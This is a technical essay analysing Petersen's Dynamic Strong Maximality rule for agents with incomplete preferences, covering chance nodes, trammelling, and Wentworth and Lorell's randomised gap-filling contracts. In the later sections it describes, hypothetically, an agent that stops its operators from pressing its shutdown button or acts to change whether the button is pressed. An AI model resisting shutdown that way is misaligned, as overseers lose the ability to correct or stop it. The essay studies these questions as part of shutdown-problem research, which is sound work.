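Closing gaps between prizes requires stronger conditions, such as Negative Dominance combined either with Independence and Unidimensional Expectations or with Personal Good. Even Lederman's combination rules out only gaps with the right structure. The agent torn between accounting and clowning satisfies Independence and Negative Dominance over lotteries on its three prizes, A, A- and B. Any extra chance of the clowning job raises expected u1 and lowers expected u2, so the agent can prefer one lottery to another only if the first gives it a better chance of A over A-, and it already prefers A to A-.

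## What is proved when chance events come between choices

Suppose an agent has traded the accounting job A for the clowning job B. If it knows that the exploiter will come back to offer A-, Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), keeps it from ending up with A-. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains theorems for trees in which chance determines whether the exploiter comes back. These theorems extend much of the protection to cases involving risk, but they do not guarantee that the agent will avoid A-.

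### Trees, plans and values

Petersen adapts his decision trees from the economist Peter Hammond. A tree has finitely many nodes. The agent picks the next node at choice nodes, has a degree of belief in each possible result of the event at chance nodes, and gets a prize at terminal nodes.

After a chance node, a plan specifies what the agent will do for each possible outcome. The uncertain trade has only three plans. The agent can keep A from the start, swap A for B and keep B whatever happens, or swap A for B and then take A- if it is offered and keep B if it isn't. Because a plan picks a definite option at every choice node, a finite tree has finitely many plans, and the agent can let a coin decide only if the tree includes the coin toss.

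Petersen compares plans using a theorem from a 2017 book by Richard Bradley. Under fairly mild conditions, Bradley represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a desirability function. The agent weakly prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first is at least as desirable according to every pair. Petersen then assumes that the agent has precise beliefs, so all the pairs share the same probability function. Any gaps in the agent's preferences therefore arise because the desirability functions rank prospects differently. This gives the multi-utility rule.

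Desirability functions come from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory assigns values to propositions. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, give its central equation. When X and Y cannot both be true,

V(X or Y) = P(X | X or Y) × V(X) + P(Y | X or Y) × V(Y).

The value of learning only that X or Y is true is the average of the values of X and Y, weighted by their probabilities. Petersen extends this equation from propositions to plans.

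### What the theorems assume

The extension is called *Material Planning*. Suppose a chance event can turn out in ways E1 to Ek, and plan p continues with p1 after E1, p2 after E2 and so on. Then each desirability function V in the agent's set gives the plan the value

V(p) = P(E1 | p) × V(p1) + ... + P(Ek | p) × V(pk).

Under the multi-utility rule, the agent then compares p with a rival plan r by these values. In the earlier example, A- is worth 0 on both u1 and u2, A is worth 1 on both, and B is worth 10 on u1 and -9 on u2. If the second offer has a 50% chance of being made, the plan to swap and accept A- if offered is worth 5 on u1 and -4.5 on u2.

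This way of valuing plans always satisfies Independence, as does the multi-utility rule. The theorems therefore don't cover an agent that keeps its preferences incomplete by giving up Independence, which was one way to resolve the conflict over apples and oranges.

*Preference Stability* means that the agent ranks any two continuations p and r the same way at every node of the tree. If ≿n and ≿m are its rankings at nodes n and m, then p ≿n r exactly when p ≿m r. An agent that grew attached to clowning after a week in the job would violate this, and so would an agent that decided to fill the gaps in its preferences. Petersen's theorems describe how an agent fares if its gaps last, so they can't be evidence that the gaps will last.

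The last assumption, *Plan-Independent Probabilities*, is that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. In symbols, P(E | p) = P(E | r) for any two plans p and r that differ only in what the agent does after E. The assumption holds if an exploiter tosses a coin to decide whether to return, but fails if he returns only when he guesses that the agent will accept A-. Petersen needs the assumption for one of his two main results under risk and drops it for the other.

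### The rule and its second condition

DSM builds on Bradley's strong maximality, which first removes every option that the agent ranks below another, then every remaining option that is exactly as good as a removed one. Bradley (2015) proved that this rule always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference. For multi-utility agents, the rule is equivalent to ordinary maximality.

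Under DSM, a plan is permissible at a node if it meets two conditions:

1. It is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node.
2. No other plan that meets the first condition was, in Petersen's words, "previously more choiceworthy".

"More choiceworthy" can't simply mean "preferred". In the original trade, where the second offer is certain, an agent that has swapped A for B can keep B or take A-, and both meet the first condition. The agent never preferred B to A-, so if the second condition were only about preferences between them, it would allow A-. The difference is that ending with B was acceptable at the start, while ending with A- was not, because A was better than A-. So A still matters after the agent has given it up, but only because it affected which plans were acceptable earlier.

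Suppose an agent has mistakenly given up A and can now get only A- or something worse, neither of which was acceptable at the start. If the second condition removed every plan that some lost option used to beat, the rule would permit nothing. But Petersen describes the condition as a partial tie-breaker among acceptable plans, which suggests that it removes a plan only in favour of another that the agent can still follow. On that reading, the agent takes A-. Nothing below depends on this reading, since an agent that has followed DSM from the start doesn't end up in such a position.

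Because the second condition is a tie-breaker, it never makes the agent choose something it disprefers. It does remove options that the agent's current preferences would allow, so it matters whether a looser rule would be enough. Petersen addresses that question in a later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. His personal page lists the paper as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

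### From certain offers to uncertain ones

Propositions 1 and 2 are about trees without chance nodes. Under Proposition 1, no series of offers can force a myopic agent, which doesn't look ahead, into a loss if the agent is Suzumura consistent and uses strong maximality. The offers could force a loss only if the agent strictly preferred each new option to the last, and the loss would then complete the kind of preference cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids. The proposition doesn't rule out losses through optional trades, such as A for B.

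Proposition 2 covers cases where chance events come between choices. It concerns naive agents, which look ahead but reconsider their plan at every node. If a naive agent uses DSM, a plan is permissible at one node exactly when the rest of it is permissible at the next node on its path. The agent can therefore reach every strongly maximal prize in the tree and no others. In the original trade, those prizes are A and B.

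Proposition 3 extends the equivalence to trees with chance nodes, given all three assumptions. A plan is permissible before a chance event if and only if what remains of it is permissible afterwards. Petersen calls this property strong dynamic consistency.

Half of the reasoning is a short calculation. Suppose the agent starts on plan p, event E occurs, and the agent now strictly prefers some continuation r to the one in its plan, pE. It could have made a different plan at the start, p*, which matches p everywhere except that it continues with r after E. For every function V in the agent's set,

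V(p*) - V(p) = P(E) × [V(r) - V(pE)].

By Plan-Independent Probabilities, the same P(E) applies to both plans, and by Preference Stability, the agent already ranked r above pE before the event. If P(E) is positive, multiplying by it changes no signs. Every function that ranks r above pE after the event therefore ranks p* above p before it, so p* was strictly better than p and p was never permissible. This means that a plan that was permissible when the agent chose it can't become impermissible just because an event in it occurred.

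The other half of the argument needs DSM's second condition. After the chance event, a continuation may look acceptable even though the plan it belongs to was not acceptable at the start. But the agent can also still follow some plan that was acceptable at the start, and by the first half of the argument that plan is still acceptable. The second condition then rules out the continuation of the unacceptable plan.

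### When the plan affects the odds

If the chance of an event depends on what the agent will do next, the calculation above fails, because p and p* no longer have the same P(E). The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, and Petersen cites Bryan Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus's sequential version with transparent boxes.

In a simple transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts a million dollars in a glass box if she expects the agent, on seeing the money, to take only that box and leave a thousand dollars lying next to it. Otherwise she leaves the box empty. Planning to leave the thousand (unless the box is empty) is worth $990,010 on average, and planning to take everything is worth $11,000. Once the agent sees the million, however, taking everything is better by $1,000. A naive agent therefore plans to leave the thousand but takes it after seeing the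 million.

This has nothing to do with preference gaps, since an agent that cares only about dollars has none. But Petersen wanted a result that covers such cases, so he turned to sophisticated agents, which reason backwards from the end of the tree and use splitting when several later choices are acceptable.

Splitting by itself is not enough, because a sophisticated agent using strong maximality can still end up with a dominated option (Proposition 4). Petersen also presented this kind of failure in a talk at Oxford, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, where he stated it for ordinary maximality and acyclic preferences. He says it happens because adding an option to a menu can rule out one of two previously acceptable options, and because backward induction compares options only locally.

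For example, suppose the left branch of a tree offers A or B, and the right branch offers A- or a third career, C, that has a gap with all the others. If the agent expects to take B on the left and A- on the right, it compares only B with A- at the first node. It does not rule out A-, because A, the option that beats it, is no longer in the comparison. DSM prevents this earlier in the backward induction, at the choice between A- and C. Both are maximal there, but C was acceptable from the start and A- was not, so the agent expects to take C. Proposition 5 generalizes this by showing that, under certainty, backward induction with DSM and splitting always leads to a strongly maximal prize.

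Proposition 6 allows chance nodes and assumes only Material Planning and Preference Stability. Under DSM-based backward induction, a plan is permissible at a node exactly when it is permissible at the next one. The agent plans backward from the end, working out which of its last choices DSM would permit, and one step earlier it considers only plans made from those choices. It values each plan using that plan's own probabilities, so it doesn't matter if the probabilities differ between plans. Any plan it accepts at the start therefore consists of choices it will be willing to make when the time comes.

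The guarantee covers only plans the agent would actually carry out. A footnote in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* limits the general result to "feasible" plans. Faced with the glass box, a sophisticated agent foresees that it would take everything, so it rules out the plan to leave the thousand and settles for $11,000. Its choices are consistent, but it is $979,010 worse off on average than it would be under another plan available in the tree. A resolute agent, which sticks to its first plan, would do better here. Petersen omits the proof for resolute agents, considering them the easiest case because by construction they never carry out a plan that was worse from an earlier point of view.

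An agent with complete preferences has the same trouble in all of these cases. Petersen can therefore fairly say that gaps in an agent's preferences don't themselves cause this trouble.

### Remembering what didn't happen

An ordinary expected-utility agent can ignore its past, at least when its plans don't affect the odds. If it picks the best available option whether a coin lands heads or tails, it has automatically followed the best overall plan. An agent with incomplete preferences can't rely on this.

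Suppose a coin toss decides which jobs the agent gets to choose between. If it lands heads, the agent can have A or B. If it lands tails, the agent can have A- or B.

| Plan | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A on heads, A- on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A on heads, B on tails | 5.5 | -4 |
| B on heads, A- on tails | 5 | -4.5 |
| B on heads, B on tails | 10 | -9 |

The agent has a gap between the two jobs on offer whichever way the coin lands. But the third plan, which gives an even chance of A- or B, is strictly worse on both functions than the second, which gives an even chance of A or B. Anyone who prefers A to A- should therefore avoid the third plan. The other three plans are maximal.

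Suppose the coin lands tails. If the agent had planned to take A on heads, it may now take A-, because that completes the first plan. If it had planned to take B on heads, it may not take A-, because that would complete the third plan, which DSM excludes. So what the agent may do now depends on what it would have chosen between A and B, even though it will never face that choice.

Proposition 3 holds only if the agent keeps a record of which plan it adopted, including the parts that chance has since made irrelevant. After the toss, A- is what remains of one permissible plan and of one impermissible plan. If the agent judged A- without regard to the rest of the plan, it would reach a single verdict, which couldn't match both verdicts from before the toss.

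The agent also needs to have adopted a plan. An agent that puts off each decision until it arrives might be disposed to take B after heads and A- after tails. Together, those dispositions form the dominated plan, but nobody could tell by watching the agent. Each choice belongs to some permissible plan, so the mistake lies only in the combination, and any single run includes only one of the two choices.

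### An offer that may never come

In this version of the example, the exploiter comes back with probability q to offer A- for B. This probability doesn't depend on the agent's plans, so all three of Petersen's assumptions hold. What DSM permits here can be calculated from the definitions, but it is not one of Petersen's results.

| Plan | Result | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | 1 | 1 |
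| Swap and hold B | B | 10 | -9 |
| Swap, then accept A- if offered | A- with probability q, otherwise B | 10 - 10q | 9q - 9 |

On u2, the third plan is never better than keeping A, since 9q - 9 is never above zero. On u1, it is worse than keeping A if 10 - 10q is below 1, that is, when q is above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, the two plans tie on u1 and keeping A is better on u2, which is enough for a strict preference. So when q is 0.9 or more, the agent prefers keeping A to the third plan, and DSM excludes the third plan. If the exploiter does return, the agent must refuse A-.

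When q is below 0.9, the third plan is better on u1 than keeping A but worse on u2, so there is a gap between them. There is also a gap between the third plan and holding B, because holding B is better on u1 and worse on u2. No plan in the tree is strictly better than the third, so it is maximal at the start.

The second condition still permits the agent to accept A- at the second offer. Both B and A- meet the first condition there, and accepting A- completes a plan that was acceptable at the start, so the second condition doesn't favor keeping B. This is true whether or not the second condition also counts plans that are no longer available, because none of those was strictly better either.

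This result holds for all of the ways of planning ahead. A naive agent may start on the third plan and is never required to abandon it. A sophisticated agent that supposes it would accept A- does not rank the resulting gamble against keeping A, so it may swap. A resolute agent may adopt the plan at the start and carry it out.

The agent can therefore trade A for B and then B for A-, even though it could have kept A for sure. DSM prevents this sequence when the second offer is certain. With q at 0.89, an agent that follows the third plan makes both trades 89% of the time.

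The threshold of 0.9 depends on the numbers chosen. It is closer to 1 when the loss is smaller, so an exploiter who tries to take less needs to leave less doubt about whether he will return. If the pay cut were a hundredth as large, so that A- was worth 0.99 on both functions, the agent could follow the third plan for any q below about 0.9989.

Oddly, the agent must also remember how likely the offer was, even though this no longer affects what the agent can get once the offer has arrived. Suppose two agents with the same preferences both hold B and are offered A-. The one that thought beforehand that the offer was 95% likely must refuse, while the one that thought it was 50% likely may accept.

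### Bad luck or a bad plan

An outcome-level loss isn't in itself a sign of irrationality. Someone who insures a house that never burns down ends up with less money than if they hadn't bought insurance, and no theorem could guarantee that an agent avoids such losses unless the agent took no risks at all.

Petersen judges plans before the chance events resolve. His standard is that the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The third plan involves neither, since the agent might keep B. By this standard, DSM does what he claims.

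Still, the third plan is hard to dismiss as bad luck, because no agent that has complete preferences, satisfies expected utility theory and prefers A to A- would follow it. The reason is much the same as in the original trade. The homeowner's premium buys some protection against fire, but it is much harder to say what an agent following the third plan gets in return for its chance of ending up with A-.

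Comparing it with a randomised plan shows that it gets nothing. Suppose that before the first trade the agent uses a random device to keep A with probability q, and otherwise swaps and holds B, refusing A- if the exploiter comes back. The two plans give these chances:

| Plan | Probability q | Probability 1 - q |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, then accept A- if offered | A- | B |
| Keep A with probability q, otherwise swap and hold B | A | B |

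The two options differ only in that the second gives A wherever the first gives A-. For any utility function u, the second is better by q × [u(A) - u(A-)], which is positive for every function that ranks A above A-. Under both u1 and u2, the difference is exactly q. At even odds, the randomised plan is worth 5.5 under u1 and -4 under u2, compared with 5 and -4.5 for the alternative. The agent can see that the randomised plan is better without an exchange rate between accounting and clowning, and without filling any gap in its preferences.

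So whether the third plan is ex ante dominated depends on which plans count as available. No plan in the original tree dominates it, but if the agent can randomise before the first trade, an available plan does for every q above zero. A theorem about DSM doesn't cover that alternative unless the tree includes it.

The timing of the information also matters. If the agent learned before the first trade whether the exploiter would return, it could keep A when he would and take B when he wouldn't. That plan gives the same chances as the randomised plan, without a randomising device. DSM would then exclude the plan that ends with A- when he returns and B when he doesn't. In the original version, the agent is exposed because it must decide whether to give up A before it knows whether the second offer is coming.

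How serious this is depends on what "invulnerable" means. DSM permits the third plan but doesn't require it, so an agent that always happened to hold B would lose nothing. But Petersen set himself a stricter standard, on which even an optional loss counts against the agent. An exploiter who values A and B equally would profit from the third plan whenever he returned, and would be no worse off when he didn't. This is close to a money pump, except that a little uncertainty prevents any plan in the tree from dominating the agent's.

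Once the random device is an explicit option in the tree, DSM requires an agent that swaps without using it to refuse A-, however likely the offer was, because the plan to accept A- was dominated at the start. If the device can be used only once, DSM still permits some plans that a second use would improve on. Suppose A- is offered at even odds. The agent could toss a coin, keep A on heads, and on tails swap and accept A- if offered. This plan is worth 3 on u1 and -1.75 on u2, and no plan with a single toss does better on both. With a second toss, the agent could get A three quarters of the time and B otherwise, which is better on both, at 3.25 and -1.5.

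## Whether permitted options disappear as uncertainty resolves

DSM lets an agent trade A for B and then B for A- when the exploiter is unlikely enough to return with the second offer, so the preferential gap between A- and B still affects what the agent may do. When the second offer is certain, an agent that has traded A for B must turn down A-, just as it would if it preferred B to A-. Avoiding losses can therefore make an agent look as though its preferences are complete.

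Petersen and Eric Chen co-wrote the part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that deals with this worry. They argue that no trammelling occurs in a tree the agent knows in full, whether or not the tree has chance nodes.

### The argument for known trees

The argument has five steps.

1. What an agent's preferences permit differs from what they make mandatory, and from what the agent actually chooses.
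2. Trammelling is a loss of permitted options. Choosing one permitted option doesn't make the others impermissible.
3. The agent chooses among whole plans, which already include a response to every result of every chance event.
4. When a chance event resolves, DSM permits the rest of a plan exactly when it permitted the whole plan beforehand.
5. Any later choice to which the agent assigns a probability belongs to the same tree, so its plans already cover that choice.

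If all five hold, no chance event can make a permitted plan impermissible while the agent is still following it.

The first step is to distinguish what an agent will do from what it has to do. Petersen and Chen take this distinction from Bradley and apply it to preference gaps. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict what it will get, but that doesn't show that it had to go that way.

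The two-step trade is a harder case than the mule. After swapping A for B, the agent must refuse A-, and an observer could predict this by treating the agent's preferences as complete. Of the five completions over A, A- and B, only the two that rank B at least as high as A are consistent with the swap, and both rank B above A-. Petersen and Chen accept that such predictions work but don't find them worrying. A- was already impermissible before the agent's first choice, because A was available and better, so reaching the second offer removed no permitted option.

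The fifth step is about an agent that has already finished its tree. Suppose it took A over B yesterday and gets the same choice tomorrow. If it expected the second choice, the two choices form one tree in which every plan leads to A or B, and DSM permits all of these plans. If it only thought a second choice was possible, the tree has a chance node and the fourth step applies.

Only the fourth step rests on theorems, and it has the same limits they do. The theorems assume stable preferences, so the argument can show that the choice rule doesn't fill gaps in the agent's preferences, but not that the agent will never decide to fill them. When plans affect the odds, the step covers only plans the agent would actually carry out.

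### Counting plans and counting prizes

Without chance nodes, every plan leads to a single prize, so it hardly matters whether one counts permitted plans or permitted prizes. The distinction matters when there are chance nodes. In the earlier fair coin toss, which offers A or B on heads and A- or B on tails, an agent that planned to take B on heads must refuse A- on tails, even though another permitted plan includes A- on tails.

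Petersen and Chen count plans, so by their count the agent has lost nothing, since DSM never permitted the combination. But if we look only at the tails branch, the agent can no longer take A-, because of what it planned to do on a branch that did not occur.

How much the agent loses in this second sense depends on the odds. With the same two utility functions and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the plans have these values:

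| Plan | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A on heads, A- on tails | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A on heads, B on tails | 4.6 | -3 |
| B on heads, A- on tails | 6 | -5.4 |
| B on heads, B on tails | 10 | -9 |

No plan beats another on both functions, so DSM permits all four. It excludes the third plan only when the chance of heads is between 9/19 and 10/19 (about 47% to 53%). Outside that range, the agent may choose B over A on heads and A- over B on tails. No completion would support both choices, because A- would then have to rank at least as high as A.

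In this tree, chance nodes mostly reduce the pressure toward a complete ranking. However, an agent that could randomise would have reason to avoid the third plan, which fits no completion. Following the second plan with probability 0.7 and the fourth with probability 0.3 would yield 6.22 on u1 and -4.8 on u2, which beats the third plan on both.

### An offer the agent didn't foresee

Petersen uses two cases to distinguish foreseen chance events from unforeseen extensions of the decision tree. In both, the agent gives up A for B and later has to choose between A- and B. In the first case, the agent knew from the start that a chance event might lead to this choice. In the second, it thought it would face no further choices after taking B.

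The first agent has one decision problem, which includes A, B and A-. If it reliably refuses A-, it does so because A was available when it made its plan. The second agent has two separate problems, comparing first A with B and then A- with B, so it never has all three options at once. If we apply DSM to each problem separately, it permits A-, and the agent may end up with a lower salary in a job it could have kept.

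To prevent this, Petersen proposes Global-DSM, which attaches the new branches to the old tree and excludes a plan if the agent passed up something better earlier. The second agent must now refuse A-. Petersen accepts that this requirement is trammelling, because the agent has a gap between A- and B and no earlier plan had ruled out A-.

The economist Evan Piermont's work supports treating the two cases differently. He argues that unawareness of one's options produces distinctive patterns of choice that no model of uncertainty can reproduce, however complex. In an intermediate case, agents expect their awareness to grow, which is how Steele and Stefánsson analyse life-changing decisions. Such an agent might think a further offer likely without being able to say what it will be. It has a probability for the event but no plan for A-, so the fifth step of the argument doesn't clearly apply to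 it.

Petersen describes the first agent's permitted plans as those that lead to A or to B, which holds if the further offer is likely enough. But if the agent keeps B when the offer doesn't come, then with u1 and u2, DSM also permits the plan to accept A- whenever the offer's probability is below 0.9. An agent that gave the offer a one-in-a-million chance may therefore take A-, while an agent that never thought of the offer must refuse A-. They differ because Global-DSM adds the unforeseen branch as though it had been certain all along. A rule for trees with both chance nodes and unforeseen branches would have to specify what probability to assign the offer retroactively.

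### What the bounds leave out

Petersen sorts trees by what the agent knows about them and by whether they contain chance nodes. His support for the claim that trammelling is absent or limited varies accordingly:

| Agent's knowledge of the tree | Without chance nodes | With chance nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it in full | Five-step argument | Five-step argument |
| Has probabilities for the possible trees | Becomes a known tree with chance nodes | Becomes a known tree with chance nodes |
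| Unforeseen branches, no new prizes | Proposition 7 | Left for later |
| Unforeseen branches, new prizes | Propositions 8 and 9, Corollary 2 | Left for later |

Propositions 7 and 8 both assume that there are no chance nodes. Under Proposition 7, if the new branches also bring no new prizes, the agent stays free to choose among all the prizes that were permitted at the start. Proposition 8 allows new prizes and guarantees free choice among the available ones, provided that each has a gap with every other and no prize beats any of them.

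Under the same assumption, Proposition 9 limits how much trammelling can occur. It divides prizes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two prizes in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent is then guaranteed to stay free to choose among at least as many prizes as there are classes. A and A- form one class and B another, so the guarantee covers A and B. Corollary 2, again without chance nodes, adds that if the best members of some number of classes are still available, the agent stays free to choose among at least that many prizes.

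Petersen suspected that adding chance nodes would not meaningfully change these conclusions, but he ran out of time to check. The abstract of his later talk, on Oxford Talks, explicitly extends the consistency result to uncertainty. It also describes an upper limit on how far a complete preference relation could account for the agent's behaviour, but does not mention chance nodes there. Nobody appears to have published the missing extension to chance nodes.

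There are reasons to doubt that it would be routine. Proposition 9 needs comparability to be transitive, because otherwise the classes don't exist. Comparability is transitive for A, A- and B, but not for lotteries over them. For example, a lottery that gives A with a 95% chance and B with a 5% chance is worth 1.45 on u1 and 0.5 on u2. The agent prefers both this lottery and A to A-, so A- is comparable to both, but the agent has a gap between the lottery and A. Many ordinary gaps have the same problem even without chance. A big enough raise would settle most people's choice between accounting and clowning, so the better-paid job is comparable to both original jobs even if they aren't comparable to each other. Transitive comparability suits an agent whose gaps no improvement can close.

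A further difficulty is that branches chance didn't select can affect which trades are permitted. Suppose the agent gives up A for a ticket that pays B on heads of a fair coin. The coin lands heads, and the agent gets an unforeseen offer to swap B for A-. If the ticket would have paid A on tails, accepting completes a plan worth 0.5 on both functions, which is worse than having kept A. If the ticket would have paid B on tails, accepting completes a plan worth 5 on u1 and -4.5 on u2, which no other plan in the tree beats. In both cases the agent holds the same job, faces the same offer and gave up the same alternative, yet any version of Global-DSM that compares whole plans would have to treat the cases differently.

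This also limits a fallback that Petersen offers. He suggests that readers who doubt the argument for known trees can apply the bounds to those trees instead, but this works only for trees without chance nodes. For trees with chance nodes, these readers still have only the five-step argument.

### Filling the gaps at the first moment

John Wentworth rejects the second step, which treats trammelling as a loss of permitted options. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks one of several permitted plans when it is switched on, then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. He thinks this just moves all the trammelling to the first moment. He compares the reasoning to saying that an agent whose preferences become complete over time isn't trammelled, because nobody knew in advance which complete preferences it would end up with.

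He worries about an agent that picks a plan in which its shutdown button stays unpressed, and then stops its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that having several permitted options isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal, which the theorems were meant to support, relies on other requirements for that.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* replaces permission with a test of revealed preferences, the preferences that an agent's behaviour shows. Suppose an agent has chances to switch between options by accepting a small loss. It accepts the loss to move from A- to A, but not to move between A and B or between A- and B, in either direction. By the reasoning of the small-improvement test, if the agent's preferences are transitive, they have a gap. Wentworth asks whether a capable agent in a rich environment would keep behaving this way.

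Petersen thought this argument roughly right, but he had pointed out earlier in the exchange that a few observed choices reveal little about preferences. Someone who takes A over B may prefer A, be indifferent between the two, or have a gap between them. Risk makes the inference harder because choices also depend on beliefs. An agent that holds B and turns down A- may have thought the offer 95% likely, in which case DSM required the refusal. It may instead have thought the offer 50% likely and simply picked B. An observer who doesn't know the agent's probabilities can't tell whether DSM prohibited A-.

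He also argued that no single complete ranking predicts what such an agent will do when the options change. The agent takes A+ or B when offered A, A+ and B, and a ranking that ties A+ with B predicts this correctly. But that ranking also puts B+ above A+, so it predicts that the agent will always take B+ if the next choice is among A+, B and B+. An agent with gaps between every A and every B might take A+.

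The point also holds when both choices belong to one decision tree. Let A be a ski trip and B a beach trip, with a plus sign for an extra dollar, and suppose the agent picks one trip from A and B+, and then another from A+ and B. It must avoid only A with B, because B+ with A+ gives it the same two trips and two more dollars. It may take A with A+, B+ with A+, or B+ with B. If the values of the trips add up, a complete ranking that tied these three pairs would have to tie A with B+ and A+ with B, which is impossible because A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B.

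But each of these pairs fits some complete ranking on its own. Petersen remarked that one can always rationalise a past decision, and that the hard part is prediction. A participant in the discussion quoted this remark and concluded that the gaps don't help, arguing that if one can always explain the agent's decision afterwards with complete preferences, one might as well build an agent that has them. However, an agent built to reproduce one run would have a fixed ranking, and in other trees it would reliably choose what that ranking favours.

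Under risk, the rejoinder also fails for some single runs. When the exploiter's return is less than 90% likely, DSM permits planning to make both trades. No expected-utility agent that prefers A to A- would follow that plan unless it cared about more than the jobs, such as how it got them. Wentworth's picture of an agent that settles on a complete ranking at the start therefore fits only some of the plans that DSM permits. The plans it doesn't fit here are again ones that a random device would improve on.

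An agent can avoid trammelling, as Petersen defines it, and still do things that worry Wentworth. Another critic described an agent that holds A and can trade it for B, then B for A+. Keeping A is impermissible because A+ is available and better. DSM permits the agent to end with either B or A+, but the agent must make the first trade to get either one. If A+ is worth 2 on both utility functions and the second trade is available only with some probability, the first trade is mandatory when that probability is at least 10/11. Below that, the agent may keep A. Every completion agrees about the mandatory trade, so making it doesn't fill a gap in the agent's preferences. But if A and B differ in whether someone presses a button, the agent has still acted to change whether the button is pressed.

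Petersen claimed that the gaps also survive the revealed-preference test. He argued that DSM will always leave the choice open among several options, and that the agent will not try to shift probability between them. With two options, this follows from the multi-utility rule. If B is better than A according to u1 but worse according to u2, then raising B's probability increases expected utility under u1 and decreases it under u2, so the gap remains whatever the odds.

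With three options, the claim can fail. The consumer with apples and oranges has gaps between keeping the current stock, gaining four apples for two oranges, and gaining four oranges for two apples. All three are permitted when they are the only options. But an equal chance of each of the three is worth about 2.67 on both of the consumer's utility functions, while the current stock is worth 0, so the consumer would give up a little to swap the stock for that lottery. Once the lottery is available, DSM no longer permits keeping the stock, even though the consumer still has a gap between the stock and each trade.

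Thornley granted that an agent that avoids every dominated plan will act, in any given tree, as if it were indifferent among the permitted options and preferred them to the rest. He left open whether it would also show the other features of preference. An agent that reliably takes B over A- because it once gave up A might not sacrifice anything to make B more likely. Wentworth's test measures whether it would, and neither the consistency theorems nor the bounds settle this. Wentworth therefore asked for a worked example in which chances to move from A- to B, and from B to A, arise only some of the time, and the agent can commit in advance, randomly if it likes, to which of them it will take.

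## Randomised agreements that fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell had already studied trades that come up only some of the time and agents that can commit themselves in advance. They conclude that an agent with preferential gaps does better by its own preferences if it commits to filling them, using a random device to decide which ones. The argument doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent, so if it works, a capable agent would give up its gaps of its own accord.

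### A committee with vetoes

The argument reverses a view Wentworth defended in 2019. His essay *Why Subagents?* treated a missing preference as a preference for keeping whatever one already has. A committee choosing a pizza behaves this way if it needs unanimous consent and one member wants pepperoni while the other wants mushrooms. Wentworth argued that such committees can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, at least over finitely many options. For the jobs A, A- and B, two members are enough, one for u1 and one for u2. He considered such a committee safe from exploitation but left its behaviour under uncertainty as an open problem.

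Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that capable members would not keep blocking trades that together would benefit them all. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Soares retells their conversation using a market with two traders, Alice and Bob. One trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. Another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. If they allowed both trades, Alice would gain two peppers overall and could give one to Bob, leaving both better off.

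Soares's other example rules out side payments and relies on chance instead. The market will get one of two offers with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, the roles are reversed. If each trader keeps a veto, the market turns down both offers. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever one comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50. The agreement has to be binding, since whoever ends up losing the dollar would rather back out. Soares also grants that utility functions alone can't settle how to divide such gains, because the scale of each function is arbitrary, so the traders need some shared idea of a fair split.

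### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell cast themselves as the committee. They have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David ranks anchovy above both and John ranks it below both, so as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. Mushroom corresponds to A, pepperoni to A+ and anchovy to B.

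The pair get a few random offers to swap their current pizza for another. They accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza, and they ignore any offers that might come later. Thornley calls this the *myopic veto rule*. Swapping mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni would leave both better off, but John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second.

So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair now have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But if offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy, this is a bad deal for David, who keeps losing anchovy and seldom gains it. To fix this, they use a random device when they sign to select which vetoes each gives up.

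Suppose that just before the last offer they hold mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If they hold mushroom, someone offers them anchovy two times in three. If they hold anchovy, someone always offers them pepperoni. Under the veto rule they refuse all of these offers. If John gives up his veto, a probability of 0.2 moves from mushroom to anchovy. If David gives up his, 0.4 moves from anchovy to pepperoni. David therefore gives up his veto only if a fair coin lands heads, which halves his shift to 0.2, the same as John's.

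| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Contract, heads | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Contract, tails | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Contract, before the toss | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Moving 0.2 of the probability from mushroom to anchovy makes David 0.4 better off and John 0.2 worse off. Moving 0.2 from anchovy to pepperoni makes John 0.4 better off and David 0.2 worse off. Together, the two moves leave each of them 0.2 better off. John does worse than before if the coin lands tails, so he must not be able to withdraw after the toss.

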